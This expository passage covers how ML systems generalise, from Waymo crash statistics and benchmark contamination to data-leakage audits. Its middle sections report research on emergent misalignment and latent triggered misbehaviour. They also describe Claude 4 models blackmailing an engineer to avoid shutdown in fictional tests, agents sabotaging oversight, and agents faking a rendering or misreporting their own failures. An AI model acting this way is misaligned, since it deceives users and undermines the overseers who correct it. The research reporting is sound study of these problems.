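The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison can therefore be used to judge whether replacing typical drivers would reduce crashes, but not whether the cars drive as well as a careful person. It is also little help in judging other companies' cars, since most competitors publish few or no mileage figures. Even the Institute had to rely on Waymo's own count of its miles.

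### What mileage can prove about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring them requires many more miles. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes were higher than $3/n$ per mile, it would have less than a 5% chance of driving $n$ miles without one. Statisticians therefore use $3/n$ as the 95% upper limit on the rate after $n$ miles without a fatal crash. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than this.

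One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet was safer than human drivers, not just as safe, could take far more driving. A similar calculation gives about 5 billion miles for a fleet whose true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first of these figures, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. This is good evidence about severe crashes as a group, but not about deaths alone.

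The human rate also varies with the type of road. Excluding freeways, the records that Teoh and colleagues used include 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

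Injury crashes are common enough to measure Waymo's rate well. With about 180 of them, chance alone could change the rate by roughly 15% either way, which is small compared with the 82% reduction.

### Why software updates complicate the count

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but each software update can change that rate. Retraining an image network with only a new random seed can alter its behaviour on unfamiliar images, and a driving update may change far more than the seed. Strictly, the miles driven before an update are evidence about a different system.

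Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month by mid-2026. If Waymo replaced its software every month and restarted the count each time, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. A month would be enough to detect a large change in injury crashes, since the fleet would have about 11 in 17 million miles at Waymo's usual rate and 64 at the human rate.

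Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, partly because smaller samples would give less certain results. This is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of its cars so far, but it can hide a bad update. If the injury rate had doubled in the last month, the combined rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles.

Restarting the count would also waste evidence, because most of a system's behaviour probably survives a typical update. Developers can use simulations to check what an update has changed before they release it. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its system. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can test a new version within days, but only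 on the situations developers reconstruct, and a simulated road may lack the details that cause a network to fail on a real one.

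## Language models from benchmarks to real work

Developers of driverless cars know roughly what to test, because the cars only have to drive. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, uses the same weights to fix software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Nobody can specify the distribution of inputs it will receive in deployment, and outsiders usually can't inspect the distribution it was trained on either.

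### From web text to automatic scoring

Engineers make a language model in stages. For pretraining, they collect text from much of the public web, along with books and computer code, and cut it into short pieces called tokens. Training adjusts the network to predict each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it, by minimising the average loss

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

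Nobody has to label this text, because each next token serves as the label. Engineers then fine-tune the network on example conversations, which turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the score might be whether the code passes its tests.

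Automatic scoring favours tasks such as sums, because a program can check them but can't easily judge whether a chart is clear or a research idea is worth pursuing. Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, have the same limitation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. A high benchmark score may therefore come from the kind of task on which the model was trained most thoroughly, much as the two-camera network's 95% came mostly from camera A.

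New data is also harder to define. A model can't have memorised a newly written arithmetic problem, but its training data contain thousands of similar ones. A freelance architect's brief may be new in a stronger sense, because it calls for a combination of skills that training rarely covered. Image researchers had a similar difficulty with CLIP, whose accuracy on drawings depended largely on drawings in its training data.

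### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, which means it is no longer a held-out test. This happens easily when developers train models on web text and researchers publish benchmarks online. Suppose a model would answer 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly without having seen them, but a quarter of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score is 0.75 × 60% + 25% = 70%. A larger benchmark with the same share of leaked questions would inflate the score by the same amount.

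Outsiders can check for this by writing a new test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang and co-authors at the company Scale AI, 2024) describes such a test for GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems. It has about 1,200 new problems, written by people and matched to the old ones on how often people solved them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

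The best models of 2024 scored almost as well on the new problems, however, and all the models could solve many of them. Contamination inflated some scores, but it wasn't the main reason for them.

Leading models have since moved far beyond school arithmetic. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Open research problems are a cleaner test, because they have no known solutions that a model could have memorised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two such problems in theoretical physics.

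A subtler problem is that developers can train a model for a benchmark without using its questions, by collecting thousands of similar tasks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student for the SAT, the American college admission test. The score then accurately reflects the model's ability on that kind of task but is a weaker guide to its ability on others. A newly written version of the same benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would do well on that too.

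Some benchmarks are faulty in other ways. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026. The group verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to decide on the other four.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning for one task can change a model's behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not warn the user about it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

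In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on an assistant giving flawed programs to people who hadn't asked for them, not on the flawed programs alone.

This is another example of underspecification. The rules "write insecure code when asked for Python" and "harm the user whenever possible" both fit the 6,000 examples. The examples contain no ordinary conversation that would distinguish the two rules, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias. To most people's surprise, that bias partly favoured the broad rule.

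In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and tested whether it was specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, with three random seeds for each. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. After training on bad car advice, one model was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and developers are more likely to overlook them.

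The team also trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving it only a score for each answer and no examples of bad ones. Rewarding wrong answers still led to broad misalignment. Because a score carries very little information, the team suggests that training drew on something the model already represented.

Later work on smaller open models supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's internal values that were associated with malicious characters. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. The model had apparently learned the malicious character in pretraining,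 presumably from the many villains in human writing, and fine-tuning selected it.

The effect is also fairly stable across subjects and training settings. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of out-of-field questions after fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport respectively. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested whether changing the learning schedule could avoid the effect, and found no run that fitted the narrow data as well and stayed better aligned. In the early BERT experiments, by contrast, behaviour outside the main test varied quite a lot between random seeds.

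Someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary business use probably doesn't need to worry much about the extreme form of this problem. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, although they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that the team could measure. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the behaviour until a particular context triggers it. A developer who tests only the task being fine-tuned would miss these problems.

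### Teaching good behaviour that carries over

Developers would like good behaviour to spread from a few examples to situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic had a reason to study this because Claude 4, its 2025 model family, sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, some models working as email agents blackmailed an engineer after learning that he was about to shut them down and finding evidence that he was having an affair.

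In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user, while the test gave the model tools and a goal to pursue on its own. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the unethical option in three such scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

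| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, the model still gave in two-thirds as often as before, even after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing nearly the same temptation. Examples that also explained the refusal helped much more.

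The advice dataset matched the best test-like data on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though the user faces the dilemma in it and the model only gives advice. More importantly, the improvement carried over to an automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues, which checked for a much wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on this audit, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment. The original test alone would not have shown this difference between the two datasets.

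Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because these two models also differ in other ways.

The breadth of the training material does not fully explain the results, because the quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the choice of situation. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Without the rewriting step, misalignment was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

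In a separate experiment, training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the constitution also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety chats brought a small further improvement, which fits the diagnosis that training had covered too few settings.

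Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how much the earlier stages of training matter. They trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values, because the fine-tuning examples were compatible with more than one set and the documents determined which one each model adopted. This suggests a practical way to deal with underspecification, at least where engineers can describe the intended rule in words, though it's difficult to imagine doing the same for a network that reads X-rays.

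Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a finite set of scenarios and that a score of zero on them doesn't guarantee safety. They also worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and don't know how well the methods will work as models become more capable.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do paid work. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use files and programs over many steps. Mazeika and co-authors introduced the index in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good.

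The best agent scored 2.5% at first. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three later models, and Anthropic published newer ones in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2:

| Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
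| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Part of the early rise came from better software around the models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the team gave the three later models more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. These additions did not alter the network itself, and a company that uses the same model without them may get worse results.

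Human judges are expensive, but the same article gives a good reason for using them. GPT-5.5 faked one rendering, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. An automatic grader given only the picture might have passed the fake, and reinforcement learning with that grader would then have rewarded it.

### Work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In an earlier trial, *How close is AI to taking my job*, the models of the time failed every task, all of which came from one researcher's work. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

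Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result, so the 65% figure doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

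Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters for any system in which a model checks its own results.

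OpenAI has measured success on the tasks its researchers hand to agents during their normal work. These come from the deployment distribution itself, although researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices probably change as they learn what agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished without human help. The figures, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are:

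| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, so an overall average would be a poor guide to performance on either.

### Poor generalisation, harder tasks or stricter grading?

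A model can score above 97% on very hard mathematics and still fail to produce an acceptable chart. Strict grading explains much of this. Suppose a client accepts a project only if it meets ten requirements, and an agent meets each one independently with probability $p$. The chance of acceptance is $p^{10}$. An agent that meets 69% of requirements would complete about 2.5% of projects, and one that meets 91.5% would complete about 41%. On these made-up assumptions, the share of requirements met would need to rise by only a third to produce the sixteenfold rise in the Remote Labor Index.

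AA-Briefcase is a benchmark of long office projects with thousands of scattered emails, messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, yet met all of them on just 3% of tasks. Most benchmark questions have a single correct answer, so they don't show how often a model meets some of a task's criteria but not all of them.

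Task difficulty is also part of the explanation. OpenAI's agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, as one would expect even if training had covered both lengths equally well. But length doesn't fully explain the differences in success, which were much larger between types of task (54 points) than between the two lengths (11 points).

The software that connects a model to a test can also greatly affect its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different adapter, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. Someone who saw only the first score could easily have blamed the network for a failure caused partly by the set-up.

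The best evidence of uneven generalisation comes from comparing models on the same work with the same graders, because the tasks are then equally hard and the grading equally strict. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's tasks. In the terms used for image networks, it had more effective robustness on this work. However, the test was small, and another favoured GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked that model first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering.

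A combined index can hide such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Epoch's index for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The model led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Part of what looks like a failure to generalise from benchmarks to work may therefore be a poor choice of benchmarks. A software company would do better to look at the software engineering scores than the overall ones.

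The gaps have nonetheless closed quickly. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled it on longer ones. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Models grew larger over this period, and their training and surrounding software improved, so we can't tell from the trend how much each change contributed. But such rapid progress makes it hard to argue that some fixed flaw in the design of deep networks keeps them from doing real work.

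Epoch's averages slightly understate the progress. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As testers remove the tasks that models master, the average will keep measuring performance on work that models can't yet do.

Researchers could measure how much of the remaining gap is due to training by using the control from WILDS and comparing a model with a second copy also trained on some of the missing kind of work. Kutasov and colleagues could run this sort of comparison for ethical dilemmas because they controlled the training data, whereas Epoch could only test finished models from other companies.

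## Interviews with practitioners and audits of published studies

Outsiders seldom know how a company collected its data or trained its network, so some researchers have interviewed the practitioners who did this work about what goes wrong. The practitioners mostly describe trouble with data. Other researchers have audited published studies for mistakes and mostly found faulty tests.

### Data cascades

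*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews in 2020 with 53 people who built AI systems for uses where mistakes can hurt people. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana. Health was the largest field, with 19 people, followed by food and farming with 10. Others worked on loans, landslides, traffic violations or poaching.

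A Google team asked practitioners about data cascades, in which a problem with the data causes further trouble later in a project. Of those practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The effects ranged from wasted work to abandoned projects and harm to the people the system was supposed to help.

| Cause | Share of practitioners | Example |
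|---|---|---|
| Messy or changing physical conditions | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the network fails to detect violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A network predicts poaching in the wrong places because most past attacks are missing from its data |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Data collectors forget to reset a GPS app, which records every hour instead of every five minutes |
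| Poor documentation | 20.8% | Collaborators change a data format, and a team loses four months of medical robotics data |

The most common cause is a form of distribution shift. Engineers often trained a network on clean data from controlled conditions, then deployed it in messier ones. One practitioner warned that a drop of oil or water can blur an image enough for a model to mistake it for cancer. These problems took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment.

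Practitioners knew that data mattered, but they had little incentive to improve it. New models led to publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to measure and rarely earned credit. Clients wanted high accuracy but were reluctant to pay for careful collection. Courses used clean, ready-made datasets, although 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch. The people recording the data often had no reason to take care either. One health worker in India lost interest because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the records.

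The interviewers asked about data sources, data quality and their effects, so they were bound to hear mostly about data. The 92% figure therefore doesn't show that data causes more failures than architecture or training.

### Deployment case studies and newer interviews

In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2020) reviewed published accounts of deployment and listed issues from the whole design cycle: seven in managing data, nine in choosing and training a model, six in checking it and nine in deploying it. They didn't rank the issues, because how much each one matters depends on the project.

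Most of the nine modelling issues concern cost or practicality, not generalisation. For example, Airbnb's search team failed several times to deploy a complex deep network before getting a system working with a single hidden layer of 32 units. The review's clearest case of distribution shift is a radio controller for the International Space Station. Its engineers tested it extensively in a ground emulator, but it couldn't handle the harsher conditions in orbit.

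More recent studies suggest that practitioners still struggle to detect failures. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of these, 70% had encountered problems with systems in operation, and keeping the model's outputs accurate was a leading theme (38%). Some of the other 30% may have had problems they didn't notice. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review that draws on interviews with 126 practitioners and surveys of 720, lists opaque model behaviour among the remaining difficulties.

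Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. One manager described a dataset of 10,000 car crashes that lacked the most severe ones, because those crashes destroy the recording equipment. The manager estimated that the missing 10% of crashes account for 95% of fatal accidents. Recording more crashes with the same equipment would not fill this gap, so engineers would need another source, such as simulation.

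The interviews also suggest that architecture affects how easily engineers can trace a fault. In a driving system with separate perception, prediction and planning, investigators can see which part went wrong, as they could after the Tempe crash. Some newer systems use a single network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. In one such system, an uneven mix of regions in the training data gave the car's driving a directional bias. The engineers had to find the causes of such faults by experiment. Different teams were also responsible for different data sources, models and checks, and nobody was responsible for the whole chain.

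One team used a network to find mistakes in its own training labels. After initial training, the engineers rechecked driving sequences with unusually high loss. This let them search far more data than people could inspect. However, the method can miss systematic errors, such as a lane marking that annotators always put in the wrong place, because the network learns those too.

### Data leakage

Audits of published studies often find data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches training. As with benchmark contamination, the held-out score is then too high, even if the training and deployment distributions are identical. When the system does worse in use, part of the drop comes from the faulty test, although all of it can look like poor generalisation.

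Doing ordinary steps in the wrong order can cause leakage. Suppose a dataset contains few examples of a rare disease, so an engineer duplicates each one until there are ten copies, then randomly puts 80% of the data in the training set and 20% in the test set. The chance that a test copy has no duplicate in the training set is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. A network could therefore identify almost every case of the disease in the test set by memorising the training set. Splitting the data before copying would prevent this.

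Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, closely examined leakage in research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed simple logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the same four that had reported an advantage for complex models.

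In one of the four, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which can leak the answer. Suppose a country's income is missing for a year in which war broke out. A program estimates it from countries that are similar in every other column, including the one that records wars. The estimate will resemble incomes in other countries at war, so a model can use it to infer that there was a war. In a real forecast, nobody knows yet whether war will break out, so this clue isn't available.

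After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had affected the simple models too, but the complex ones gained more from them. The complex models were methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Deep networks are probably at least as vulnerable, since they can memorise even random labels.

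Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews that had found leakage in other fields. Their totals have changed as they added reviews and revised what they counted:

| Version | Fields | Affected papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 preprint | 17 | 329 |
| 2023 article | 17 | 294 |
| Online list, updated May 2024 | 30 | 648 |

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included all 62 papers from a review of COVID-19 imaging in their count. Princeton University's online list of the same name includes only 16 of them. Almost a quarter of the 648 papers on the list come from a single review of legal research, in which 156 of 171 papers had faults.

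The totals don't measure how common leakage is, because the two researchers looked for reviews that had found errors. In the reviews that give a rate, the share of papers with leakage ranges from 15% in one neuroimaging review to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging. The true number of affected papers is probably higher than 648, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found its leak.

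Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include testing on data that don't represent the population a paper makes claims about, such as testing a pneumonia network at one hospital and claiming that it works at others. Some of the papers they count therefore have a performance gap caused by ordinary distribution shift, with no information passing from the test data to the training data.

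### COVID-19 imaging models

In a well-known audit, Roberts and co-authors (2021) reviewed studies of models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 62 after screening for relevance and quality, and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

*The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, a separate review, summarises the faults the auditors found. Datasets were too small or too mixed, researchers had combined data badly, and validation was inadequate. Some models were overfitted, matching their training data too closely. In the 16 papers with leakage, the faults included having no separate test set, using the same images for training and testing, and testing on unrepresentative patients. Combining images from different sources also made the shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues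 found more likely.

Haste may explain some of these faults. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* had found 34 diagnostic models based on medical images by 7 April 2020, less than a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But audits of less urgent research have found similar faults.

### Faults by step of the design cycle

Several medical audits use PROBAST, a standard form for judging a study's risk of bias. Auditors rate the risk from the choice of patients, the inputs, the outcomes and the analysis as low, high or unclear. *Artificial intelligence in ovarian cancer histopathology* applied the form to 45 models that analyse tissue images and rated 37 at high risk overall. *Individualized prediction models in ADHD* covered 100 studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, not all of which used deep networks, and rated 67 at high risk.

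The table compares these ratings with the faults in Princeton University's online list. The first column of numbers counts reviews that found each kind of fault, and the other two count models or studies at high risk. A review, model or study can appear in more than one row, and a dash means the audit had no such category.

| Step | Leakage reviews (of 41) | Ovarian cancer models (of 45) | ADHD studies (of 100) |
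|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients or other cases | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Choosing and measuring inputs | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Labelling | – | 13 | 19 |
| Choosing an architecture | – | – | – |
| Training and testing | 38 | 37 | 61 |
| Deploying and revising | – | – | – |

Faults in training and testing are by far the most common in all three columns. Of the 41 leakage reviews, 14 found papers that had no separate test set, which was both the most frequent problem and the most basic. Another 11 found papers with related cases in both the training and test sets, such as different images of the same patient.

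Training and testing share a row because PROBAST's analysis section covers overfitting and small samples as well as the test itself. The leakage column is also weighted towards testing, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for faults that inflate test scores.

The pattern is less clear in a 2025 audit, *Artificial Intelligence in Lymphoma Histopathology*, which rated none of 41 models at low risk. High-risk ratings were most common for the choice of patients (10 models). The audit rated the risk in the analysis as unclear for 37 models, a rating that auditors give when a paper doesn't report enough detail.

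### Why architecture rarely appears

Sambasivan and colleagues' interviews and these audits contain almost no evidence that architecture causes failures, but neither was likely to produce any, because the interviewers asked mainly about data and PROBAST has no section on architecture.

Practitioners can also report only what they notice. They can easily see a drop of oil on a lens or a missing column in a spreadsheet, but to detect a poor inductive bias they usually have to train another network and compare the two, as researchers did in the prostate cancer experiment. Without such a comparison, a company whose network has a poor inductive bias might reasonably conclude that it needs better data. That could even be the right remedy, but the engineers would not have learned why the original data was insufficient for that network.

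Audits of published research also provide little evidence about commercial products. Kapoor and Narayanan excluded products from their survey and note that companies can detect leakage by first deploying a model on a small scale, which academic researchers often can't do. Leakage may therefore be less common in products that companies test this way. But a company can keep an unsuccessful product private, whereas auditors can inspect a published paper and sometimes its code. Practitioners may also be unwilling to discuss their employer's worst failures, even anonymously.

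### Checklists and reporting standards

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about leakage. In it, researchers explain why the test data could not have influenced training, why each input would be available when making a real prediction, and why the test set represents the population they make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan later helped introduce REFORMS, a broader checklist for scientific papers that use machine learning.

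Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that their info sheet would have revealed every leak in the four flawed civil-war papers. This is weak evidence of its effect in practice, because they already knew what the errors were. A researcher who doesn't realise that filling in missing values can leak information might confidently give a wrong answer on the sheet. Reviewers also can't check the answers without the code and data, and reading the four papers alone would not have exposed the errors.

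Kapoor and Narayanan cite earlier work that found checklists improved reporting in the few fields that adopted them. Better reporting makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't necessarily prevent them. In the lymphoma audit, for example, fuller reporting would have let the auditors judge the 37 analyses they had to rate as unclear. Researchers could test whether a checklist also prevents leakage by comparing the code of papers published before and after a journal began to require the checklist.
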